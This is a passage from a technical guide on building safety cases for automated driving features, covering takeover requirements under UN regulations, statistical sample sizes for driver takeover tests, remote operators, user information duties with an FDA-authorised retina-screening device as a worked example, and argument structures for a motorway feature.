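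Fewer warnings may not mean that a lockout works. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered over 12,000 miles and triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings. As the weeks passed, fewer warnings escalated beyond the first stage. The drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learned how quickly they had to touch the wheel. To tell which, a developer has to measure where drivers look between warnings.

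### What Regulations 157 and 171 require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road on motorway-like roads. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The motorway feature would fall within its scope.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The demand must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and within four seconds it must escalate and include vibration unless the car is stationary. The system keeps driving during the demand. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start sooner after a severe failure. The regulation does not guarantee that every driver can regain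 control within ten seconds.

For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 95 km/h the motorway car travels 264 metres in ten seconds and then needs 87 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre. The demand must therefore come at least about 350 metres before the event, or about 440 metres for a gentler stop at 2 m/s². Drivers with unsettled steering might need 920 metres, so a maker who knows of the event in advance should have the car issue the demand much earlier.

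Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. At least two indicators, such as blinking, deliberate body movement or use of the controls, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of continuous warning it must issue a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep immediately after the last confirmation, the car can take 30 seconds to detect this, another 15 to issue the demand and at least 10 more to begin stopping. In those 55 seconds, a car at 95 km/h travels about 1.45 kilometres. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay is not dangerous in itself, but the safety case cannot rely on the driver during that time.

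Two indicators of a driver's state provide less protection than they appear to if both come from one camera. Sunglasses, for example, may hide both blinking and eye closure. A seat sensor or steering input would fail for different reasons, so an assessor should ask for one of these to be combined with the camera.

When a driver responds to a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off automated driving, for example by checking gaze or head movement. Entertainment on the car's own displays must stop when the demand begins.

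UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which assist a driver who remains responsible throughout. The version published by the EU gives its entry into force as 22 September 2024. Because the driver has to supervise constantly, the limits on inattention are much tighter than in Regulation 157. The system monitors the driver's hands and eyes, and prompts the driver to look back at the road after no more than about five seconds of looking away. If the driver does not respond, it escalates its warnings and finally stops the car. Prolonged or repeated inattention disables the system until the driver next restarts the car.

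Newer UN rules allow some of these systems to operate hands-free on motorways and to start manoeuvres by themselves. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers become less attentive as such systems improve, while they remain legally responsible for everything the car does. The main safeguard is that the driver stays "visually engaged". The 21 drivers who hit an object they were looking at are evidence for ETSC's objection. A maker could reply, probably correctly, that looking at the road is still much better than looking away, but that supports a claim about gaze, not about controllability.

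### Regulation 185 and the proposals to tighten it

Regulation 185 and its global counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26, adopted in June 2026, cover automated driving systems more broadly. They rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures, so the maker of the motorway feature has to argue that its takeover design is adequate, whereas under Regulation 157 it could have cited a specified number of seconds.

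The rules classify features that need a fallback user, such as the motorway feature, as ADSF-1 and those that do not as ADSF-2. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that an ADSF-1 system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safer state, which the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition".

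In April 2026, the standards organisation SAE proposed a correction to the draft guidance on where vehicles should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the correction as requiring features of both types to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain, even when a driver is present.

In late September and early October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes to the provisions on deactivation, the process by which the system gives up control. The first change, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, concerns when this process starts. The sponsors find the existing text unclear on this and want an advance notice to the user not to count as the start. For the motorway feature, this would let the system give the quiet notice a minute ahead without starting the deactivation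 process.

During deactivation, the system would give a visual signal, plus sound, vibration or both, until the process ended. If the system had started the deactivation and the user did not re-engage within the expected time, it would escalate the warning. It would ease the warning once the user was re-engaging with enough time left. When deactivation began, the vehicle would stop any activities it had provided or enabled only because it was driving itself. This would stop a film on the dashboard but not one on the driver's own phone, and Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device slows takeovers. The developers therefore have to test takeovers by drivers who are holding phones.

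The sponsors also want to redefine "suitably engaged". Instead of touching the steering wheel, the user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls. The sponsors would also require the user to have responded appropriately to the transfer. A May 2026 correction, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), changed the text to refer to gaze directed at "the" relevant area for driving. The proposal would allow several areas, because a driver who checks a mirror before changing lane is also engaged in driving.

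The system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This might reduce unsteady steering after a handover. It could also confuse a driver who has just taken the wheel and feels the car steering against them, so the maker would have to test whether drivers let go of the wheel when this happens.

Under the central proposal, if the user was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the system would end the deactivation and carry out its fallback. If the user had started the deactivation, the system could instead resume its previous operating state. In either case, it would promptly tell the user that the process had ended and why. If there was too little time for a transition, an ADSF-1 would go directly to fallback to avoid handing the car to an unprepared driver.

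Another change would prevent an ADSF-2 from starting to deactivate at the user's request unless it could assess the user as available to drive. If a passenger woke up and pressed the button, the car would respond but would not hand over control without that assessment.

These are proposals, not requirements. The working group that receives them decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, but an assessor can already use the proposals as a list of questions about a takeover design. In the same round of documents, the UK also noted that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision, so a maker may comply with a clause on the interface even though nobody has specified how to check it.

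### How many drivers to test

Developers can work out how many drivers a controllability claim needs in the same way as for detection tests without a miss. If the true share of drivers who succeed is *c*, the chance that *n* independent drivers all succeed is *cⁿ*, and this has to fall to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*c*)

For 85%, this gives −2.996 / −0.1625 = 18.4, so the developers need 19 drivers. The last column allows for one driver who fails.

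| Controllability claimed | Drivers needed if all succeed | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

ISO 26262 sorts hazards into controllability classes. C0 covers situations that are controllable in general. In C1 at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to integrity level D, C2 to level C, and C1 to level B.

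Teams customarily claim C2 when they test 20 drivers and all 20 succeed. The custom comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance, and ISO 26262 accepts such a result as adequate support for the rating. But 20 out of 20 shows, at 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of drivers can control the situation, which is short of the 90% that C2 requires. The test is a practical compromise from a time when drivers were awake, looking ahead and holding the wheel. If the driver may be absorbed in a film, an assessor has good reason to ask for at least 29 drivers, all succeeding.

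Good designs can also fail the test. An interface that 95% of drivers can handle has only a 36% chance of producing 20 successes in a row. After a failure, teams may be tempted to make a small change and try again. If only 85% of drivers can handle the interface, it has a 4% chance of passing a single test but an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. The safety case should therefore list every test the team ran, with its result.

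The evidence is even weaker for subgroups. If four of the 20 drivers are over 70 and all four succeed, the result shows only 47% controllability for that age group. A team also cannot test ten drivers three times each and count 30 independent results, because the same people repeat the test and know what the chime means after the first trial.

Developers should define a successful takeover before the test begins. If the definition is only "hands on the wheel within ten seconds", a driver who then drifts into the next lane will pass. For the worn markings, the developers could require that the car stays in its lane, that no other driver has to brake hard, and that the driver's steering variation returns to its normal level within 40 seconds.

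The UN guidance may not specify how many participants a test needs. A European Commission proposal of 30 April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. It removes references to user numbers and to statistical methods for setting the sample size, and encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. This leaves room for sensible engineering judgement, but it also allows a manufacturer to present 40 scenarios with six drivers in each, which would show at most 61% controllability in any one scenario.

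Even after a large takeover test, the fleet will still have many failed takeovers. At the rates assumed earlier, 100,000 cars leave their operating limits about 100,000 times a year. If drivers take over successfully 85% of the time, about 15,000 attempts fail each year, and at 99% about 1,000 still fail. Testing takeovers can help reduce how often the car relies on its fallback, but the fallback has to work whatever the test result.

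### Objections to takeover tests

Participants know they are in an experiment, so they expect something to happen. The meta-analysis supports this concern, since drivers respond sooner once they have experienced a takeover in the same session. Researchers usually respond by disguising the purpose of the test, letting people drive uneventfully for half an hour or more, and counting only the first takeover request. This reduces the effect but does not remove it, because someone who has travelled to a laboratory and put on an eye tracker is still unlikely to fall asleep. Counting only the first request also makes the test expensive, because 299 results need 299 participants.

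Simulator results are also open to doubt, because nobody can be hurt in a simulator and most simulators reproduce braking and steering forces poorly. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on a public motorway. Drivers generally resumed control faster on the road, but times in the two settings were strongly correlated. A simulator is therefore reasonable for finding out which of two alerts works better. It provides weaker evidence for an absolute claim such as "95% of drivers respond within ten seconds", although in this comparison the error was on the cautious side, since simulator times were generally longer. The handovers in this study were calm, and researchers cannot ethically stage a real emergency in traffic, but developers can repeat the most important scenarios on a test track with soft dummy vehicles.

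The third difficulty is that most tests measure a driver's first encounter with a feature, while owners use it for years. Practice should help drivers recognise the chime and find the controls, but they may also learn that the car usually handles situations without their help, as Victor's drivers apparently did after only half an hour. Developers need to test novices because every owner has a first takeover, and they can also test drivers who have used the feature for several months. If the two groups' results differ, the safety case should use the worse one.

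These problems bias the results in different directions and do not fully cancel out. A maker could allow for them by treating the measured controllability as an upper estimate and setting the time budget from the slowest drivers in the test, plus a margin. This would make the system somewhat less convenient, because the car would have to request control earlier or hold its lane for longer.

### Remote operators

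The task of a human operator in a control room depends on their role. A UK paper of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides remote support into four categories. Remote termination disables the automated features until someone re-enables them. In remote fleet management, staff observe the vehicles without driving them. A remote assistant provides information while the system continues to drive. A remote driver performs the driving task.

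Remote assistance is the easier role to support with evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance for cases where the system needs help with tactical functions, such as how to pass an obstruction, but continues to perform the entire driving task. If the remote assistant is slow, the car waits. The assistant has to notice the request, study the camera images, understand why the car needs help, choose an answer and send it. The dangerous error is a quick but wrong answer, which can happen when a van hides a cyclist from the cameras. Tests should therefore score whether the answer was right as well as how long it took.

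A remote driver must do almost everything a driver in the car does, with less information. The remote driver cannot feel the vehicle lean in a bend, distances are harder to judge on a screen, and every image arrives slightly late. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres before the driver's response to an event reaches it. If the connection drops for two seconds, the vehicle travels nearly 17 metres with nobody driving, unless it can stop by itself. Tests should use the delays and dropouts that occur on the real network, including at busy times.

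Operators who supervise several vehicles must also divide their attention. If one person covers ten vehicles and each independently needs help 2% of the time, two or more will need help at once about 1.6% of the time, or 23 minutes in a full day. A power cut or a storm can make many vehicles need help together, so overlaps become more frequent. The operator also spends the first seconds of every request recalling which street the vehicle is on and what it was trying to do, which a driver in the seat could tell by looking out of the window.

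The UK paper suggests possible new requirements for how the system performs when expected remote support does not arrive. Makers can test this before any rule is made by having the operator not respond and observing what the vehicle does.

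## Writing user information and passing the limits to operators

A takeover request in the motorway feature gives the driver ten seconds, which leaves no time to look up what the chime means. Drivers need to know before they set off that the car may hand back control and what to do when it does. A correct handbook is only part of the evidence that they know this, because many owners may never open it.

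### What users need to know

User information must cover the intended use, operating limits, known failure modes, performance in different conditions or for different groups, any required training, and what to do when the system stops working. The table shows possible handbook entries for the motorway feature, with illustrative figures.

| Content | Handbook entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The car drives itself on mapped motorways while you sit in the driver's seat. You may read or watch a film, but you must not sleep. |
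| Operating limits | The feature works by day, above 4 °C, and not in heavy rain or fog. You cannot switch it on outside these limits. |
| Known failure modes | The car may occasionally brake hard for an object that is not there. |
| Performance | The car drives at up to 95 km/h on dry roads and 80 km/h on wet ones. In 500 hours, expect about six requests to take over because of road or weather conditions. You will often see no reason for them. |
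| Training | Before first use, complete the lesson on the car's screen, which includes a practice takeover while parked. |
| When the feature stops | When the chime sounds and the film stops, look at the road, take the wheel and steer. If you do not take over within ten seconds, the car will begin to bring itself to a stop. |

The handbook omits the rain limit of 3 mm per hour because no driver can measure it, but an assessor or a company running a fleet of these cars needs the figure. The sentence about requests without a visible reason prepares drivers for false alerts. It may make them less likely to ignore the chime, although the maker would have to test this.

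The entry on false braking discloses a residual risk but does not reduce it. Some drivers will foreseeably ignore the instruction not to sleep, so the car also needs its driver monitor.

### Duties in the EU and the United States

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include the accuracy the provider has tested and users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the maintenance the system needs and any circumstances that could create risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", so an assessor should ask why if a provider leaves it out.

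Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement. In either case, the instructions must describe the measures.

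Neither article applied yet in autumn 2026, because an amending regulation had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In 2030, a clinic could therefore still be using a device that lacks Article 13 instructions.

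The two articles would not apply directly to the motorway feature. The Act leaves cars to vehicle legislation, which has to take the Act's requirements into account, and a private driver does not count as a deployer. The maker can still use Article 13 as a checklist.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that labelling identify compatible input devices, describe the development and test data, and report performance with confidence intervals and for important subgroups. It also recommends disclosing known limitations that are too minor for a formal warning, such as a training set with few patients who had a rare form of a disease.

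Some of the recommended details concern the hospital's own data. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both record a patient's "sex", but one may mean sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. If users can adjust a device's alert threshold, they also need to know its current setting. FDA encourages manufacturers to put such information on the screen where users need it, as well as in the manual.

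The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was among FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the lower-priority B-list. FDA's recommendations are not binding, but its regulations for a particular type of device can be.

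### The label of an autonomous retina test

The FDA set binding labelling requirements for one type of device when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, without a doctor reading the images. A member of staff takes two photographs of each retina. The software then reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it has not, or that the images are too poor to judge.

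The main trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, according to FDA's authorisation summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. None had visual symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took further images with a different camera, and expert readers graded them without knowing the device's result.

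Among the 819 participants with both results, the device detected 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4% against a target of 85%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without the disease, a specificity of 89.5% against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The device detected everyone at level 43 or higher on the severity scale, on which the disease threshold is level 35, but missed three of the 19 participants whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

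Digital Diagnostics now sells the device as LumineticsCore. The table compares limits in the device's US label, as given in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* in July 2026, with the evidence from the trial.

| Limit or instruction | Evidence | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 22 or over | Participants were 22 to 84 | No results for children or younger adults |
| No visual symptoms, and no previous laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina | Participants had no symptoms or earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Retinas with symptoms or past treatment may look different |
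| Not for pregnant patients | FDA's summary gives no results for them | No known miss rate for this group |
| Topcon NW400 camera only | The device's test images came from this model | No known miss rate with another camera |
| Retest or refer if there is no result | 10 of 38 participants whose images were too poor had the disease | A missing result is no sign of health |
| Not for glaucoma or other diseases | The trial assessed only retinopathy and related swelling | No detection rates for other diseases |

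LumineticsCore's camera limit reflects what its maker has tested, not a general limit of the technology. FDA's indications for EyeArt, a competing device, name three cameras. To add a second camera, LumineticsCore's maker would need evidence that the device works with that camera's images.

There is also evidence to support the training requirement. The developers aimed for previously untrained operators to obtain usable images from at least 80% of patients, and the reported rate was 96%. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, while nearly 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. But every operator in the trial received the training, so the trial cannot show how much the training contributed. FDA's summary gives the number of patients without a usable device result as 33 in one place and 38 in another. This changes the share of patients with a result only slightly (96.1% against 95.6%),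 but an assessor should ask the maker to resolve the discrepancy.

The share of results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, about 24% of participants had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 48% of positive results and about 98.5% of negative results correct. A clinic needs both the accuracy figures and a description of the trial population to estimate how many healthy patients it will refer.

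FDA cleared later versions of the device in June 2021 and June 2022. The 2022 version has the same indications and camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The 2021 clearance cites the original trial for its clinical results. An assessor should therefore ask what has changed in the software since 2018 and how the maker showed that the trial's results still apply.

The current label clearly warns users that the device will miss some cases. Its instruction for negative results is less precise. It says staff should encourage the patient to test again "at an appropriate point in the future". A clinic cannot check whether it has followed this instruction until someone sets a date for the retest.

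### Conditions passed to an operating organisation

Under the European railway signalling standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case lists safety-related application conditions, which are the rules for installation, operation and maintenance on which its argument depends. The company that builds the equipment into a railway must show in its own safety case that it meets each condition, or pass the condition on to someone who can meet it.

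Suppose the supplier of an obstacle detector for level crossings assumes that somebody will clean its lens every week. The installer leaves once the detector is in place, so it passes this condition to the company that maintains the track. If that company never receives the condition, the detector will gradually become less reliable, even though the supplier's argument was sound and the installer followed the drawings. The safety cases need to record both that the installer passed on the task and that the maintenance company accepted it.

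Driverless shuttles need a similar division because the manufacturer does not run the service. Under France's 2021 decree on automated road transport systems, the designer prepares the technical system's design file, and the service organiser submits the safety files for a particular route. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes the company responsible for the driving system from the licensed operator of a driverless service. The manufacturer can show that its shuttle detects pedestrians in certain conditions, but the operator has to show that its route and staff keep the shuttle within those conditions.

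Each condition needs someone responsible for carrying it out and a check that would show if they hadn't. The next table gives an invented example for a shuttle.

| Manufacturer's condition | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run on two west-facing streets when the sun is low | Control-room supervisor | Compare vehicle logs with sun positions every month |
| Clean the sensors before service | Depot technician | The shuttle refuses to start if its test image is blurred |
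| One remote assistant for at most three shuttles | Duty manager | Compare staff logs with the number of shuttles in service |
| Keep hedges from hiding people at the stops | Town council, under contract | Measure visibility at each stop every month |

The council's hedge-trimming is the hardest condition for the operator to guarantee. If the council falls behind, the operator must be able to slow the shuttle near that stop or close the stop. Otherwise the manufacturer's argument depends on the council trimming the hedge on time, and its gardeners may not know that the shuttle exists.

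Too many conditions can also undermine the argument. If a manufacturer passes on 120 conditions, the operator meets each on 99% of days, and lapses are independent, all 120 hold on only about 30% of days. Operators should check the conditions with the worst consequences most often, and manufacturers should replace as many as they can with design changes. An operator who cannot meet a condition has to tell the manufacturer before service starts.

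### Whether information reaches people and changes what they do

*Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that most people did not read the manuals for everyday products, and that younger people were less likely to use them than older ones. The findings came from questionnaires completed by 170 people over seven years and from two smaller diary studies. Car owners may take more care, because cars are more dangerous than most of these products, but a maker cannot assume this without evidence.

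Car owners' knowledge of their driver-assistance systems is also poor. In a 2018 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, McDonald, Carney and McGehee found that nearly 80% of owners of cars with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limitations or had wrong beliefs about what it could detect. Only about half of those who had bought from a dealer recalled being offered training, but nearly 90% of those offered it accepted. This suggests that dealers could reach many more owners by offering training to every buyer.

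Product names affect what owners expect of a system before they have read anything about it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) surveyed some 2,000 American drivers about five partial-automation systems identified only by name. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. News coverage and advertising may have contributed to the difference, because many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system.

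A system's name is only one influence on what users expect of it. A 2022 survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot but allows hands-free driving, so experience with the system probably matters as well, and a cautious name will not correct expectations that come from daily use.

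Training can improve understanding, at least for a while. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) gave 24 people general information, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial before they used automated driving in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved their understanding and their use of the controls. But the experimenters made sure that people read the manual, and without that supervision, buyers might not read it.

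Users may also forget limits they never encounter. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 drivers a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of an adaptive cruise control, then had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The drivers' understanding moved closer to how the system actually behaved, but they tended to forget problems they had read about and not experienced. This is a serious problem for safety information because the most dangerous failures are usually rare. The motorway feature could show a reminder of one limit on the screen every few weeks or offer a practice takeover when the car is parked.

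Knowing about a limit also does not ensure that users respond correctly. In a simulator study by Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), information about a partially automated car's capabilities did not sufficiently help drivers decide when to take over. The test-track collisions described earlier support the same conclusion. Good information can therefore support the claim that users know what to do, but showing that they do it requires evidence from takeover tests.

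### Tesla's descriptions of Autopilot

Tesla's manuals told drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, but authorities and accident victims argued that the company's public descriptions suggested otherwise. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also cited a passage on Tesla's website that described a system designed for trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla also stated there that the current features required active supervision.

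In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading. It gave the company time to correct the marketing before a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars would begin. Tesla responded that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that customers understood the system, because those who overestimate it have no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

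In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so the suspension would not take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It also went to court that month to challenge the finding.

The Florida case followed a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. A Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was looking for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. According to the manual, the steering function was meant for highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce this limit.

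In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The plaintiffs had argued both that the design was defective and that the warnings were inadequate, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the public claims contributed.

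A maker can reduce this risk by treating the product's name, advertisements, dealers' scripts and executives' public statements as user information. Somebody with authority to stop publication should check each against the handbook. For the motorway feature, an advertisement showing a sleeping driver would contradict an operating limit, even if it carried a warning in small print.

### A comprehension test with a pass mark

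Medicine manufacturers already test whether people understand their package leaflets. A 2009 European Commission guideline suggests that a leaflet passes if, for each question, at least 16 of 20 participants can find and understand the information. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that at least about 60% of users can do so. This may be adequate for a leaflet that people can reread at home, but it is weak evidence for an instruction that a driver has to remember at 95 km/h.

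The developers of the motorway feature could set a stricter test. They write four critical questions, each describing a situation:

- The chime sounds while you are watching a film. What do you do?
- You press the button in heavy rain. How can you tell who is driving?
- You feel tired with an hour of motorway left. May you sleep while the feature is on?
- The car has asked you to take over and you have taken the wheel. Who brakes for the queue ahead?

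Participants answer in their own words. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a quarter of those who don't know the answer would guess correctly, so 90% correct answers could mean that only about 87% knew. Two people should score each answer against criteria the developers wrote in advance.

The information passes if at most two of 61 participants answer any given critical question wrongly. For each question, a pass shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable users know the answer, by the same method as for the takeover tests. To pass reliably, the share of users who know the answer has to be considerably higher than 90%. If it is 95%, the chance of passing on that question is only 41%, and if it is 98%, the chance is 88%. If 99% know each answer and errors on different questions are independent, the chance of passing on all four is about 91%.

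The participants should be ordinary buyers who have received the information in the usual way, including through advertising and the dealer's explanation. Giving them an hour to read the manual would test how well it is written, but not whether the information reaches users. The developers should also test a separate group of 61 owners after six months, because people may forget limits they have not encountered. If these owners fail, the maker can repeat the lesson in the car, simplify the limit or have the car enforce it.

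## Combining the design argument with the operating arrangements

By now the developers of the motorway feature have detection tests, a set of operating limits, takeover trials and a comprehension test. None of these shows by itself that the car is safe to sell. The safety case has to connect them so that an assessor can see what each one supports and what would follow if it were wrong.

### The argument for the motorway feature

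The top claim is that the feature is acceptably safe when private owners use it on mapped motorways. Five claims support it. For each of these, the table gives the evidence, one defeater (a specific reason to doubt the claim) and the developers' answer to that defeater. All figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within its limits, the feature fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Three million hours of driving without a dangerous failure, plus separate tests of the camera and radar | Test drivers may have braked before some failures could develop | Replay every intervention in simulation and count it as a failure unless the car would have coped |
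| 2. The feature stays within its limits, apart from about one exit in 500 hours | Attempts to switch it on in every excluded condition, and logs of exits during trials | The stored map does not show new roadworks | Detect signs and cones, and count each entry into roadworks as an exit |
| 3. The car recognises at least 99% of exits | 300 staged exits without a miss | The fog check uses the camera that fog blinds | Add a visibility sensor that does not use the camera |
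| 4. After a recognised exit, the driver takes over or the fallback makes the car safe | Takeover trials with ordinary drivers, and 300 fallback runs without a failure | A driver who grabs the wheel unprepared switches the fallback off | Keep steering support active until the driver steers steadily |
| 5. Drivers know the limits and their own tasks | Comprehension tests with new owners and after six months | Drivers who know a limit may still not act on it | Claim risk reduction only for takeovers that the trials measured |

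The answer to the last defeater also prevents the developers from counting the benefit of user information twice. The drivers in the takeover trials had received the ordinary handbook and lesson, so their results already include any benefit from it. The developers should therefore not reduce the calculated risk again because owners are well informed.

The developers must also justify why these five claims are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of justification a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their own templates to save space, but say that a real safety case must spell them out. For the motorway feature, the developers can start from the four states in York's SACE guidance. Claim 1 covers a car driving itself inside the limits. Claims 2, 3 and 4 cover a car driving itself outside them, because they make that state rare and bring it to an end. When the driver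 is driving, the feature only has to stay off outside its limits, which is part of claim 2.

The four states leave out the case where nobody is driving, which may happen if the driver wrongly believes that the feature is on. The developers therefore need a sixth claim, that drivers know at any moment who is driving. The paused-simulator test can support this claim.

### Where published structures place limits, interface and information

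Some published argument structures treat operating limits as background. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument for an automated vehicle into several parts, including a product argument about the vehicle, a process argument about the organisation that builds it, and a soundness argument about how the team dealt with uncertainty in the reasoning. It puts the ODD in a separate context argument, which gives outside assessors the knowledge that insiders take for granted.

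This makes the argument easier to follow. But if the rain limit appears only as context, nobody has claimed that the car obeys it. The product argument could be sound for rain up to 3 mm per hour while owners' cars drove themselves in 6 mm per hour.

SACE gives limits a larger role. Hawkins and colleagues split the claim that a system is safe throughout its life into two, one for operation inside its defined context and one for operation outside it. To support the first claim, developers write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole system must behave. They then show that the safety requirements deal with each hazardous scenario. If a scenario needs further constraints, such as a reduced domain or capability, they must justify those too. The pattern cites the same justification report for the requirements and the constraints, so an assessor should check that the report contains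 separate evidence for the constraints.

Bloomfield and colleagues place limits in a template for a safety monitor, where an environmental guard checks the conditions. The template suits limits that equipment can enforce, such as the one on rain. It works less well for instructions such as "you must not sleep", because the developers also need evidence about people.

The most detailed recent example for road vehicles concerns automated trucks that travel between logistics centres. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue that such a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, which excludes heavy snowfall. Their supporting claims are that the truck measures each condition correctly, recognises when it has left the ODD, and then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a safer state. The general framework they used lacked the claim about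 the manoeuvre, so they added it for the truck. A team that used the framework unchanged could have shown that the truck recognises heavy snowfall without showing that it responds.

The truck argument goes from recognising an exit to performing the manoeuvre, with no driver in between. The developers of the motorway feature have to add the driver's takeover at that point, along with the interface that supports it. The five Adelard templates by Bloomfield and colleagues would give them little help. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, the monitor, an ML-based sensor and later changes to the system, but none is devoted to operators or the interface, so a team could complete all five and still have no argument that drivers take over.

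In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make the role of people explicit in the safety case. Their balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) structure joins an ethics argument, a system safety argument based on SACE, and arguments about the AI models themselves. The system safety argument includes meaningful human control, alongside measures such as redundancy and monitoring. They warn that human oversight can fail for organisational as well as technical reasons, for example when staff do not feel safe to disagree with the AI. An interface test with individual users would not detect this problem.

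The interface can also create hazards. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study cars that follow instructions in ordinary language, such as to overtake or reverse. They propose one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones, and apply both to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The motorway feature takes much simpler instructions, but the same two claims apply to it. It must refuse to switch on in heavy rain, and it must give control back to an attentive driver who asks for it.

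User information is the least visible of the operating arrangements, and none of these structures gives it a main branch. Loba and colleagues use their context argument to explain the system to assessors, not drivers. In SACE, a team could include instructions among its requirements or constraints without claiming that users understood them. Developers therefore have to add claim 5 themselves.

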